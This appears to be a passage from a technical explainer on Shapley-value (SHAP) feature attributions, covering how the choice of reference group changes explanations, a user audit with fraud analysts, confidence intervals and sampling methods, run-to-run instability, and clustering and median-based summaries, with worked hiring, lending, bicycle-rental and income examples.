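| Why did the model reject this applicant when it accepted those? | The accepted applicants | Marginal |
| Does changing the entry for sex affect this score? | Cases of the other sex | Marginal |
| How much does knowing this person's sex tell us about the score, directly or through other features? | All applicants | Conditional |
| How would the score differ if this person's circumstances did? | Cases in the other circumstances | Causal |

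Defaults have advantages. Two analysts with the same data can get the same answer, nobody has to construct a causal model, and it is harder to pick a reference just because its result is convenient. Comparing with all the data, the default, also suits a broad question, such as what is unusual about a case. It suits a narrower question only by chance, as the Lending Club example showed. Only empirical evidence can show whether an explanation that better matches the question helps people make decisions.

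### An audit with fraud analysts

The most direct evidence on how people respond to the variants comes from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, an audit published in April 2026 by researchers at the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Nearly half of the participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. The cases came from five datasets (maternal health, German credit, home equity credit, income and real card payments) and two types of model.

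Participants saw the model's score and its percentile for each case. They also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", except in a control condition without explanations. They judged whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. The researchers assigned the eight Shapley variants at random and kept the display the same, so only the attributions and the reasons derived from them differed.

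The table shows odds ratios from statistical models that adjust for factors such as the dataset, the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. For clarity, the comparison is with the average explanation.

| How the method fills in absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
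| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform draws | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Independent draws | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual inputs | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No variant produced a statistically significant change in accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 for the marginal payoff and from about 0.8 to 1.7 for independent draws. Errors in the model's own scores had a much larger effect, with an odds ratio of 0.19.

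Confidence rose most with conditional fill-ins, counterfactual inputs and averages. The researchers warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without deciding any better. Their claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is a little strong, because the increases for uniform draws and the marginal payoff were well within the margin of error.

The audit also tested whether common evaluation scores predict how people respond. Filling in with zeros did best on the removal test, which measures how quickly a model becomes uncertain as the features with the highest attributions are removed. Using cases with a chosen range of outputs did best on three other measures, including how few features account for most of the total attribution. Participants found these two variants the least clear of the eight.

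An analysis of individual cases confirmed the mismatch. None of the scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and participants were less confident when the attributions concentrated on fewer features. The researchers did not test whether the scores predicted accuracy.

The variant with a chosen range of outputs is the closest to Merrick and Taly's comparison with accepted applicants, so its poor clarity rating is evidence against choosing references to fit the question. But the paper's description of the display doesn't mention that participants were told the reference group. A participant who read "Age value of 70 is high" would probably take it to mean high compared with everyone, especially as the screen also showed how each feature varied across the dataset. An explanation is likely to confuse people if they aren't told which question it answers.

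The results for two other variants are hard to interpret because their attributions were often wrong about the most important feature. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each Shapley calculation. The networks identified the correct top feature in 80–90% of cases for six of the variants, but in only 63% for the conditional payoff and 53% for counterfactual inputs. These two variants raised confidence the most, so participants may have been reassured by incorrect attributions.

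## Estimating attributions and measuring their uncertainty

The reference cases and the payoff determine exactly one correct attribution for each feature of the explained case. Software usually reports an estimate, which can be wrong for four reasons.

| Source of error | What could have turned out differently | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing references | Which members of the reference group the software used | More references |
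| Sampling coalitions | Which of the $2^M$ coalitions the software evaluated | More coalitions, or an exact algorithm |
| Unrepresentative data | Which people the dataset includes | Data that match the intended population |
| Refitting the model | Which model the training produced | More training data |

Uncertainty about which question to ask is separate from all of these. For the man the stricter hiring model accepted, the attribution of "good lifter" is 0.45 against all applicants and 0.90 against rejected ones. Both values are correct, and an interval around either one doesn't account for uncertainty about which the reader wanted. In the Lending Club example too, changing the reference group moved the attributions by far more than the width of their intervals.

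### An interval from one-to-one comparisons

Proposition 1 makes the error from drawing references easy to measure. The attribution against a reference distribution is the mean of the attributions against its members, so we can estimate it like any other mean. Draw $N$ references $r_1, \dots, r_N$ independently, and let $a_j = \phi_i(v_{r_j})$ be the attribution of feature $i$ against the $j$th one. If these attributions have variance $\sigma^2$, their average $\bar a$ has variance $\sigma^2/N$. For large $N$, the average is approximately normal, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Using the sample standard deviation $s$ in place of $\sigma$ gives Merrick and Taly's 95% confidence interval:

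$$\bar a \pm \frac{1.96\, s}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

The interval requires no Shapley calculations beyond those for the estimate itself, but the software has to keep the attribution against each reference. KernelSHAP normally averages the model's output over all the references before it calculates attributions, so it doesn't produce a separate attribution against each one.

In the hiring example, we can work out the spread exactly. Against all applicants, the attribution of "good lifter" is 0 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.4. The mean is 0.45 and the variance is

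$$\sigma^2 = 0.1 \times 0.5^2 + 0.4 \times 1^2 - 0.45^2 = 0.2225 .$$

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.47. With 100 references, the margin is 1.96 × 0.47 / 10, or about 0.09.

| Reference applicants | Attribution of "good lifter" | Standard deviation | 95% interval with 100 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 ± 0.09 |
| Rejected applicants | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 ± 0.04 |

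The formula can fail badly when an attribution depends on a few rare references. The attribution of "male" is nonzero only in comparisons with women, who make up a tenth of the applicants. With ten references, there is a 35% chance of drawing no women. Every comparison then gives "male" an attribution of zero, so the interval is 0 ± 0, although the correct value is 0.05.

Merrick and Taly's bicycle example shows how large the error can be on real data. With 100 references, their estimate for the hour of the day was −10 rentals, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, so the first estimate probably had the wrong sign. The interval for whether it was a working day was −1 to 12 with 100 references and 0.6 to 2.0 with the full test set. The intervals for the hour cover only the average across comparisons. The first implies that individual comparisons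 had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, so a precise average near zero does not mean that the hour made little difference in each comparison.

The interval from the full test set, 0.0 to 5.1, makes sense only if the hours in that set are a sample from a longer period. If the question is only about those hours, the calculation has used all of them, so there is no error from drawing references.

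### Why a narrower question can be easier to answer

In the hiring example, restricting the references to rejected applicants cut the margin by more than half. The reason is that the variance in a mixed group has two parts, one from differences within each subgroup and one from differences between subgroup averages. If subgroup $g$ has share $p_g$, mean $\mu_g$ and variance $\sigma_g^2$, then

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_g p_g \sigma_g^2 + \sum_g p_g (\mu_g - \mu)^2 .$$

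Half of the applicants are rejected, with a mean attribution of 0.9 for "good lifter" and a variance of 0.04. The other half are accepted, all with attributions of zero. The variance within the subgroups averages 0.02 and the variance between them is 0.2025, so about 91% of the total variance in the broad comparison comes from mixing two groups that correspond to different questions. Asking only about rejected applicants removes that share.

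Restricting the references can also increase the standard deviation. For "male", it rises from 0.15 to 0.20 because the restriction removes the accepted men, against whom the attribution was always zero.

A narrower question also leaves fewer cases. If a group contains a share $q$ of the available cases, its interval is narrower than the one for everybody only if its standard deviation is less than $\sqrt{q}$ times the overall one. If a lender accepts 15% of applicants, the standard deviation for accepted applicants must be less than 39% of the overall one. Rejected movers meet the condition, since $0.20/0.47$ is about 0.42, which is less than $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. With 100 applicants, about 50 of them rejected, the interval for the rejected group would be 0.90 ± 0.06, compared with 0.45 ± 0.09 for all 100. A more specific question, such as one about rejected applicants of the same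 age with the same employer, might leave only three or four cases, too few for the formula to be reliable.

### Sampling the orderings as well

The calculation so far assumes the software computes each single-reference attribution exactly. With two features, this takes four runs of the model, but with 30 it takes about a billion. A common shortcut is to average each feature's marginal contributions over a random sample of feature orders.

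Merrick and Taly extend their interval to cover both kinds of sampling. For each reference $R$, the software draws a random set of orderings $G$ and calculates an estimate $\hat\phi_i^{(G)}(v_R)$. If this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for every reference, and if $G$ and $R$ are independent, then Proposition 1 gives

$$\phi_i(v_D) = \mathbb{E}_{R,G}\bigl[\hat\phi_i^{(G)}(v_R)\bigr].$$

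The attribution is again a mean of independent draws, but each draw is now a reference together with its orderings. The same formula therefore gives the interval, with the estimates replacing the exact attributions $a_j$.

Suppose we use one random ordering per reference in the hiring example. Against a woman who does not lift well, "good lifter" scores 1 if it is added last and 0 if it is added first, instead of always scoring 0.5. Against all applicants, the variance rises from 0.2225 to 0.2475, and the interval widens only from 0.45 ± 0.09 to 0.45 ± 0.10. Against rejected applicants, the margin of error grows from 0.04 to 0.06.

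A short calculation shows how to divide a fixed budget between references and orderings. Let $\sigma_R^2$ be the variance between references and $\sigma_G^2$ the average variance between orderings for the same reference. With $N$ references and $k$ orderings for each, the variance of the final estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{Nk} = \frac{k\,\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_G^2}{Nk} .$$

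For a fixed total $Nk$, this is smallest when $k = 1$. If references are plentiful, drawing a new reference for every ordering is therefore better than using many orderings for each of a few references. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) reports experiments consistent with this. In its setting, each random draw of the data defines a game, as each reference does here. The choice of games caused most of the variance in the estimates, and that variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of games.

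Estimates need to be unbiased because averaging over more references does not remove bias. If a method overstates an attribution by 0.05 against every reference, averaging over 10,000 references produces a very narrow interval around a value that is 0.05 too high.

### How KernelSHAP estimates the coalitions' part

KernelSHAP does not obviously meet this condition. It treats the attributions as the coefficients of a regression that predicts each coalition's payoff from its members. For $M$ features, it minimises

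$$\sum_{0<|S|<M} w(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)},$$

while requiring the attributions to sum to the payoff of the full coalition. With these weights and every coalition included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP saves time by fitting the regression to a random sample of coalitions.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, show that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the correct values as the sample grows. They could not prove that the estimates are unbiased, because the regression solution multiplies two quantities that depend on the same random sample. By calculating one of these quantities exactly, they derived a provably unbiased version, but on four datasets it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as ordinary KernelSHAP to reach the same accuracy.

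A model without interactions helps explain this gap. For such a model, the regression fits every payoff perfectly, so ordinary KernelSHAP finds the exact attributions from any sufficiently varied sample of coalitions. The unbiased version still has random error, because it does not adjust for which coalitions were sampled. In Covert and Lee's experiments, the bias of ordinary KernelSHAP was negligible next to its random error, so they recommend the ordinary version in practice. Someone who wants the joint interval can use random orderings, which are unbiased, or give KernelSHAP enough coalitions per reference to make its bias unimportant.

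Covert and Lee also found that pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of all the other features, made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. They propose stopping when the largest standard error falls below a small fraction $t$, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, the software can also forecast how long this will take. If the largest standard error is 3% of the gap after 1,000 samples, reaching 1% will take about 9,000 samples in total.

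*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) improves the choice of coalitions. KernelSHAP favours very small and very large ones. Musco and Witter instead sample using leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can affect the solution. For this regression, that means choosing a size from 1 to $M-1$ with equal probability, then choosing a random coalition of that size. With ten features, about 39% of KernelSHAP's draws contain exactly one or nine features, compared with 22% under leverage score sampling.

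The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, provably achieves a regression fit close to the best possible one with a number of coalitions roughly proportional to $M \log M$. Its average error was about half that of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. Chen and colleagues later proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too. Leverage SHAP takes the payoff as given, so it reduces only the error from sampling coalitions. If the payoff comes from 100 unrepresentative references, the method will accurately estimate attributions against those references.

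### Is the top feature really on top?

Many explanations list only a few top features, so readers may care more about the ranking than about the exact values. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether an observed ranking would stay the same with more sampling. Their procedure starts with the top feature and checks whether its lead over all the others is too large to be due to chance. If so, it moves on to the next feature, and stops at the first one that fails.

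The tests were applied to neural networks on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 repetitions per input. The share of runs with a wrongly verified ranking never exceeded the chosen error rate. On German credit data, with an error rate of 5%, the tests could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

Close rankings are expensive to settle. If two features' attributions differ by $\Delta$, and single samples have variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$, the number of samples needed for each feature is roughly

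$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{\Delta}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

for a 5% error rate. If both standard deviations are 0.1, separating attributions that differ by 0.02 takes about 190 samples each. A difference of 0.005 takes over 3,000. Goldwasser and Hooker's StableSHAP algorithm therefore spends most of its effort on features whose order is unclear. It cannot simply keep adding samples until a test succeeds, because repeated testing gives chance more opportunities to produce a false result. When a comparison fails, it discards the samples for those two features and draws a larger new set.

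When all features share the same references, an interval for the difference between two attributions directly checks their order. Suppose the references are drawn from all applicants. The attribution to "good lifter" exceeds the attribution to "male" by 1 when the reference is a man who does not lift well, and the two are equal for every other reference. With 100 references, the mean difference is 0.40 ± 0.10, so "good lifter" clearly ranks above "male".

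Rankings of features by their average importance over many cases can be more stable than attributions for a single case. In *φ-Table* (2025), rankings computed from 50 cases largely agreed with rankings computed from up to 600. This stability is of little help to a rejected applicant, because their explanation concerns only their own case.

### Choosing references more carefully than at random

Random sampling represents a dataset inefficiently, since reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many references. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024, *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*) instead use kernel thinning, which selects a small set of real cases whose distribution stays close to that of the full data. The measure of closeness is the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between the two sets' averages over a family of smooth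 functions. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the error in any coalition's payoff is at most this discrepancy times a bound on the size of the model's output.

On five datasets, choosing references by kernel thinning reduced the error of SHAP and a related measure of overall importance by 20–45% compared with random samples of the same size. The results also varied about half as much from run to run. Random sampling typically needed two to three times as many references to match kernel thinning. Selecting 128 cases from 20,000 took less than a second, whereas explaining 9,000 predictions with 128 references took half an hour.

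Baniecki and colleagues measured error against explanations that used the full validation dataset, so their results show how well a small set replaces that dataset, but not how well the dataset represents the population. Merrick and Taly's interval does not apply to thinned sets, because the selected cases are not independent draws. Their formula would usually make the interval too wide, since thinning reduces the error of the average without reducing the variation among the individual comparisons.

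For models built from decision trees, sampling is often unnecessary. On a graphics processor, the algorithm by Nadel and Wettenstein explained millions of cases against millions of references in 16 seconds. Algorithms like this process the references once and reuse the result for every explained case, so the running time grows with the sum of the two numbers rather than their product. They also cover every coalition exactly. The first two sources of error then disappear, as long as the dataset itself is the intended reference group.

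### How often do repeated runs disagree?

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures how much these errors matter with typical settings. The study used four datasets, on income, diabetes and two kinds of credit risk, and five types of model, from single decision trees to neural networks. In the main test, the researchers kept the trained model and the explained case fixed, computed the explanation five times, each with a new background of 100 cases, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They did this with backgrounds chosen by random sampling, kernel thinning, k-means clustering and a method that samples evenly across the range of predictions.

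The table shows how often two runs disagreed about the top feature for one of the neural networks, an FT-Transformer.

| Dataset | Cases explained | Random sampling | Kernel thinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 32.0% |

Give Me Some Credit is a dataset for predicting serious payment problems within two years. For 67.7% of its cases, the five runs with random backgrounds did not all give the same top feature. These differences came from the backgrounds alone, because the model has ten features and the software's budget of 1,024 coalitions covered every subset of them. Kernel thinning reduced the differences on this dataset, but not on the two smaller ones.

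A larger background reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. With random sampling on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the set of top three features differed between two runs in 49% of comparisons with 100 references and in 19% with 1,600. Explanations of high-confidence predictions were not always stable either.

The attributions changed little between runs, so these figures do not mean that nearly half of the explanations were badly wrong. Only 6.7% of the people in this dataset had serious payment problems, and many attributions were small, so the researchers suggest that slight changes could reverse the order of features that were almost tied. However, they did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features in individual cases. When two features are practically tied, it is best to report the tie instead of ranking one above the other.

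Some disagreements were larger. For one applicant in the German data, whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, no two of the five runs agreed on the top three features. The attribution of the number of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. This case was extreme. For the typical applicant, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. The software also sampled only a small fraction of the 65,536 possible coalitions of the 16 features, so both kinds of sampling may have contributed to the disagreement.

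The researchers recommend repeating the calculation and reporting how the results vary. Users should also average the runs, because by Proposition 1 the average over five random backgrounds of 100 cases each is the attribution against all 500. This average is more precise than any single run, and the variation between the five runs gives a rough estimate of its remaining error.

### Stable answers to a different question

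K-means produced the most stable explanations in the study, but they often differed from explanations that used the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features under k-means differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random sampling and 16% for kernel thinning. Across all five models, k-means attributions were on average about three to eight times as far from the full-data attributions as those from random sampling. Some of the neural networks gave slightly different outputs in the full-data runs, which makes their comparisons less reliable, but the decision tree did not have this problem.

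In the hiring example, k-means with two clusters puts the men who lift well in one cluster and everyone who does not lift well in the other. The second cluster's centre is (0.8, 0), because 80% of its members are men. The study's version of k-means rounds each coordinate to the nearest value in the data, which gives (1, 0), a man who does not lift well. The two clusters are equally large, and as shown earlier, an even mix of these two types of applicant gives the hired man attributions of (0, 0.5) instead of (0.05, 0.45). Because the background no longer includes any women, "male" receives zero on every run. The mean reference prediction is still 0.5, so the attributions have the same sum as before, and checking it would not reveal the error.

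Whether (0, 0.5) is an error depends on the estimand. It exactly explains why the model scored this man higher than a half-and-half mix of men who lift well and men who don't, so an analyst who chose two representative profiles on purpose and described them to the reader would have made no mistake. But if the explanation is presented as comparing him with all applicants, it is off by 0.05 for each feature. Only using more clusters can bring the result closer to (0.05, 0.45), because repeating the calculation or evaluating more coalitions brings it closer to (0, 0.5).

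Random sampling and kernel thinning approximate the full dataset instead, so their error relative to it should shrink as the background set grows. Stable results across runs do not show what a method is designed to approximate, as Hentschel's neutral set illustrates. An analyst can check whether a compressed background is good enough for its stated purpose by comparing a few of its explanations with ones computed from the full data.

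### When the data misrepresent the population

All the intervals so far rely on the references coming from the right population. If the dataset leaves out some kinds of people, a larger sample from it only makes the estimate for the wrong population more precise.

Suppose women make up 30% of the moving company's applicants but only 10% of those in its records, because the records leave some women out. Suppose also that, as in the records, five in nine men and no women lift well. The table shows the attributions for the hired man.

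| Reference applicants | Attributions from the records (male, lifter) | Attributions for the real applicants (male, lifter) |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | (0.05, 0.45) | (0.15, 0.46) |
| Rejected applicants | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.25, 0.75) |

When the reference is all applicants, the attribution of "good lifter" hardly changes, but the attribution of "male" triples. When the reference is rejected applicants, the attribution of "good lifter" falls from 0.90 to 0.75, far outside the interval of 0.90 ± 0.04. The comparison with rejected applicants had the smaller sampling error, but its attribution of "good lifter" is much more sensitive to the missing women.

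One way to express this uncertainty is to state a range of plausible populations and calculate the attributions for all of them. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) develops this idea for independent features. It treats each attribution as a function of the features' probabilities and finds its smallest and largest values within the plausible range. In one example, a feature's attribution ranges from 5/36 to 8/27 (about 0.14 to 0.30). This interval shrinks only if someone learns more about the population. Drawing more references, which would shrink a confidence interval, does not affect it.

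### When refitting the model matters

A rejected applicant needs an explanation of the model that rejected them. An interval for this explanation should not include the uncertainty from refitting, because another model trained on the same data might have produced different explanations but did not make the decision. A bank that retrains its model every month may still want to know how much its explanations would change. On the two smaller datasets in the multiplicity study, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model with a new random seed generally changed the explanations more than drawing a new background did. On the two larger datasets, drawing a new background changed them more.

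Refitting matters most to researchers who use attributions to learn about the world. A doctor, for example, might want to know which symptoms predict a disease, regardless of the model used. The function to explain is then the true average outcome for people with features $x$, $\mu_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, which nobody knows exactly.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for a feature's average importance across the population, measured by the mean absolute or mean squared attribution. If we treat a fitted model's attributions as the true ones, the model's errors carry over into the estimate. Many training methods deliberately shrink effects to avoid overfitting. If a model understates all of a feature's effects by 10%, the feature's attributions are also 10% too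 small, and its mean squared attribution is 19% too small. Drawing more references does not correct this. The usual intervals would be valid only if the model approached the truth faster than flexible machine-learning methods can.

Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add two corrections. One uses the differences between people's actual outcomes and the model's predictions to estimate how the model's errors affect the result. The other corrects for error in the estimated attributions. To estimate the mean absolute attribution, they must also replace the absolute value's sharp corner at zero with a smooth curve.

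The method requires that any combination of one person's features with another's be possible in the population, a condition that recalls the problem of impossible composites. The hiring example violates it because no woman in the pool lifts well, so we cannot learn from the data what value the true function would take for a woman who did.

These intervals describe average importance, not the explanation of a single case. For single cases, Whitehouse and colleagues point to an earlier method by Miftachov and colleagues. That method requires the attributions to vary smoothly with the features, and its precision improves more slowly as the data grow.

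## When an average attribution hides opposite comparisons

Even a precise mean attribution can mislead, because a feature can raise the prediction relative to some references and lower it relative to others. Its average attribution may then be close to zero even if the feature matters in almost every comparison.

Merrick and Taly found this in their bicycle model, which predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May. When they compared that prediction with all the hours in the data, the mean attribution was only 3 rentals for hour of day, against 47 for temperature. Yet hour of day had the largest absolute attribution of any feature in over 60% of the single-reference games. Sorting the comparisons into five clusters shows why.

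| Cluster | Share of references | Mean reference prediction | Hour | Temperature | Working day | Humidity | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 | −28 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 | 16 | 9 | −1 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

Weighting the hour's attributions by the cluster sizes gives

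$$0.129(-86) + 0.276(140) + 0.105(-247) + 0.325(31) + 0.165(-57) \approx 2.3 ,$$

which matches the reported 3 apart from rounding. Clusters 2 and 4 contribute about +49 rentals and the other three about −46. Without the signs, the same weighted average is 95 rentals, so the hour moves the prediction by at least that much in an average comparison.

The hour's mean attribution of 3 is still correct for a comparison with the average prediction of 151. The hour explains little of why this prediction is 59 higher, because 9 p.m. is neither a quiet time nor a busy one. But this doesn't mean that the model hardly uses the hour. Cluster 2, which has a mean prediction of 28, probably consists mostly of hours in the middle of the night, and cluster 3 probably consists mostly of the busiest hours of the day. The hour is the main reason this prediction differs from those in either cluster.

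### Clustering the attributions

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw many references and compute the attributions against each one. With five features, every reference yields a list of five numbers.
2. Apply k-means to these lists, so that references with similar attributions end up in the same cluster.
3. Report each cluster's share of the references, its mean prediction and its mean attributions.

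By Proposition 1, a cluster's mean attributions equal the attributions computed with that cluster as the reference distribution. They therefore sum to the input's prediction minus the cluster's mean prediction, which for cluster 3 is 210 − 375 = −165.

Step 2 groups the attributions, whereas the k-means backgrounds discussed earlier group the inputs. In the hiring example, grouping the inputs into two clusters separates good lifters from everyone else, even if the model hires all men and ignores lifting. For a hired man who lifts well, the attributions (male, lifter) are then (0, 0) against the first group and (0.2, 0) against the second. Grouping the attributions instead puts all the men in one cluster, with (0, 0), and all the women in the other, with (1, 0), which is the distinction the model uses.

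Merrick and Taly say that they chose five clusters arbitrarily. A single cluster reproduces the overall mean, and one cluster per reference reproduces every individual comparison, so adding clusters makes the explanation more detailed but longer. For the hour feature, five clusters account for about 80% of the variance, since the cluster means have a standard deviation of about 117 rentals, compared with roughly 130 for the individual comparisons. K-means divides attributions even when they vary smoothly, so the clusters may not correspond to distinct kinds of reference.

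Clustering cannot detect cancellation within a single comparison, because there is only one reference and so nothing to cluster. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a feature's contribution can be positive for some coalitions and negative for others, and that the Shapley value averages these too. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two yes/no features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When (1,1) is compared with the reference (0,0), each feature adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, so both attributions are zero.

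### Five comparisons behind one income prediction

Merrick and Taly also clustered the comparisons for the well-educated person whose predicted probability of a high income was only about 0.06.

| Cluster | Share of references | Mean reference prediction | Relationship | Capital gain | Education | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
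| 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.04 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.03 |

Cluster 2 contains over half of the references. Their predictions are as low as this person's, so there is almost no difference to explain, and including them dilutes every attribution in the overall mean. Cluster 3 isolates the effect of capital gains, which dominated the comparison with uniform draws. Only 4.4% of the references here fall in this cluster, so that comparison rarely applies. In cluster 4, marital status and relationship lower the score while education raises it.

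Clusters 1 and 5 have the same mean prediction, 0.67, but different explanations. Marital status has the largest attribution in cluster 1, and education has by far the largest in cluster 5, presumably because those people have even more education. Across the whole dataset, education's mean attribution is only −0.01, which combines −0.47 in the smallest cluster with +0.08 in a much larger one.

The Lending Club clusters help explain why the rejected borrower's debt-to-income ratio and credit score each received an attribution of 0.00 against all applicants. The cluster means for the debt-to-income ratio range from −0.06 to +0.04, so its zero comes partly from positive and negative values cancelling out. For the credit score, the cluster means stay between −0.01 and +0.01, so its zero comes mainly from small differences.

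### From a cluster to a question

A cluster can suggest a better question than the one the analyst began with. But the attributions define the cluster, so "why did this person score lower than the people in cluster 5?" means little to anyone else. The analyst has to describe the cluster's members by their features. If most of them have graduate degrees, the question becomes why the model scored this person lower than people with graduate degrees. The reference group should then contain everyone with a graduate degree, including those in other clusters, so the attributions may change.

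Decision trees can supply such descriptions. Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, discuss earlier methods that use them to divide a dataset into subgroups with readable labels. Their own tool lets the user choose the subgroup. On the bicycle data, it first plots the average prediction for each hour of the day, with peaks at rush hour. Adding "weekend" replaces those peaks with one in the afternoon, and adding "winter" narrows the group again. The user can see where 9 p.m. falls on each curve instead of reading one average over all hours. Because FINCH uses only recorded cases, at least 50 per subgroup, it avoids impossible combinations of feature values, but its curves also reflect whatever else changes with the hour, such as temperature.

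Choosing a question after seeing the answers is risky because someone who would rather not discuss marital status could present only cluster 5, where education dominates. Every number would be correct, but the explanation would be based on just 2.1% of the references. Reporting all the clusters with their sizes makes this kind of selection harder to hide.

K-means groups references with similar attributions, so the narrow intervals that Merrick and Taly report within clusters, at most ±0.0115 for the income model, do not account for this selection. It is safer to use half of the references to find a cluster and write down a membership rule, and the other half to compute the attributions under that rule. This guards against chance patterns, although an analyst can still pick the most convenient of several real ones.

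### Taking the median instead

Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, object that clusters may differ greatly in size. This objection is weak if the report states the sizes, since readers can then see which patterns are rare. For models that predict how long patients will survive, Ter-Minassian and colleagues prefer a single summary, the median, because a few very long predicted survival times can pull the mean far above what is typical.

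Their method, median-SHAP, changes the payoff. It starts from the conditional payoff and replaces each average with a median:

$$v_{\text{med}}(S) = \operatorname{median}\bigl[f(R) \mid R_S = x_S\bigr] - \operatorname{median}\bigl[f(R)\bigr].$$

The Shapley formula then applies as before. The efficiency axiom holds for any payoff, so the attributions now sum to the difference between the prediction and the median prediction.

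One of their examples shows the benefit of using the median. A model with one feature outputs $-x$, or $-x - 1{,}000$ if $x$ is above 0.99, and the reference values are uniform between 0 and 1. The mean prediction is −10.5 and the median is −0.5. An input of 0.8 has a prediction of −0.8, so its attribution is +9.7 relative to the mean and −0.3 relative to the median. The median's negative attribution better reflects the typical comparison, because the input's prediction is lower than those of 80% of the references.

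Taking the median of each feature's single-reference attributions would be simpler than Median-SHAP, but these medians may not add up to the difference between the prediction and the median reference prediction. Suppose the stricter hiring model has hired a man who lifts well, and the three references are a man who does not lift well, a woman who does, and another man who does. The attributions to being male and to lifting well are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), respectively. Each feature's median is 0, so the medians sum to 0, but the hired man scored 1 and the median reference prediction is 0, so the sum should be 1. Median-SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5), which has the correct sum.

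Ter-Minassian and colleagues' method takes a new median for every coalition. It never runs a single-reference game against the "median individual", the person whose prediction is the median, but they interpret their attributions as a comparison with that person. In their heart-attack data, this is a 59-year-old with congestive heart failure, a body mass index of 29.3 and a heart rate of 117. They see an advantage in comparing a patient with a real person. In the hiring example, two references have the median prediction of 0, and the attributions of (0.5, 0.5) don't match the comparison with either of them.

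The median does not prevent cancellation either. Ter-Minassian and colleagues illustrate the problem with the model $1000x_1 + x_2$ and the input (0, 1), with independent features normally distributed around zero. The first feature has a mean attribution of zero, although it changes the prediction by about 800 in a typical comparison. Median-SHAP also gives this feature zero because the distributions are symmetric.

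The median can remove a pattern that the mean retains. For the model that hires all men, nine in ten applicants score 1. Every median is therefore 1, and a hired man receives zero attribution for both features. The comparison with women gave "male" a mean attribution of 0.10 under the marginal payoff, but it doesn't affect the median.

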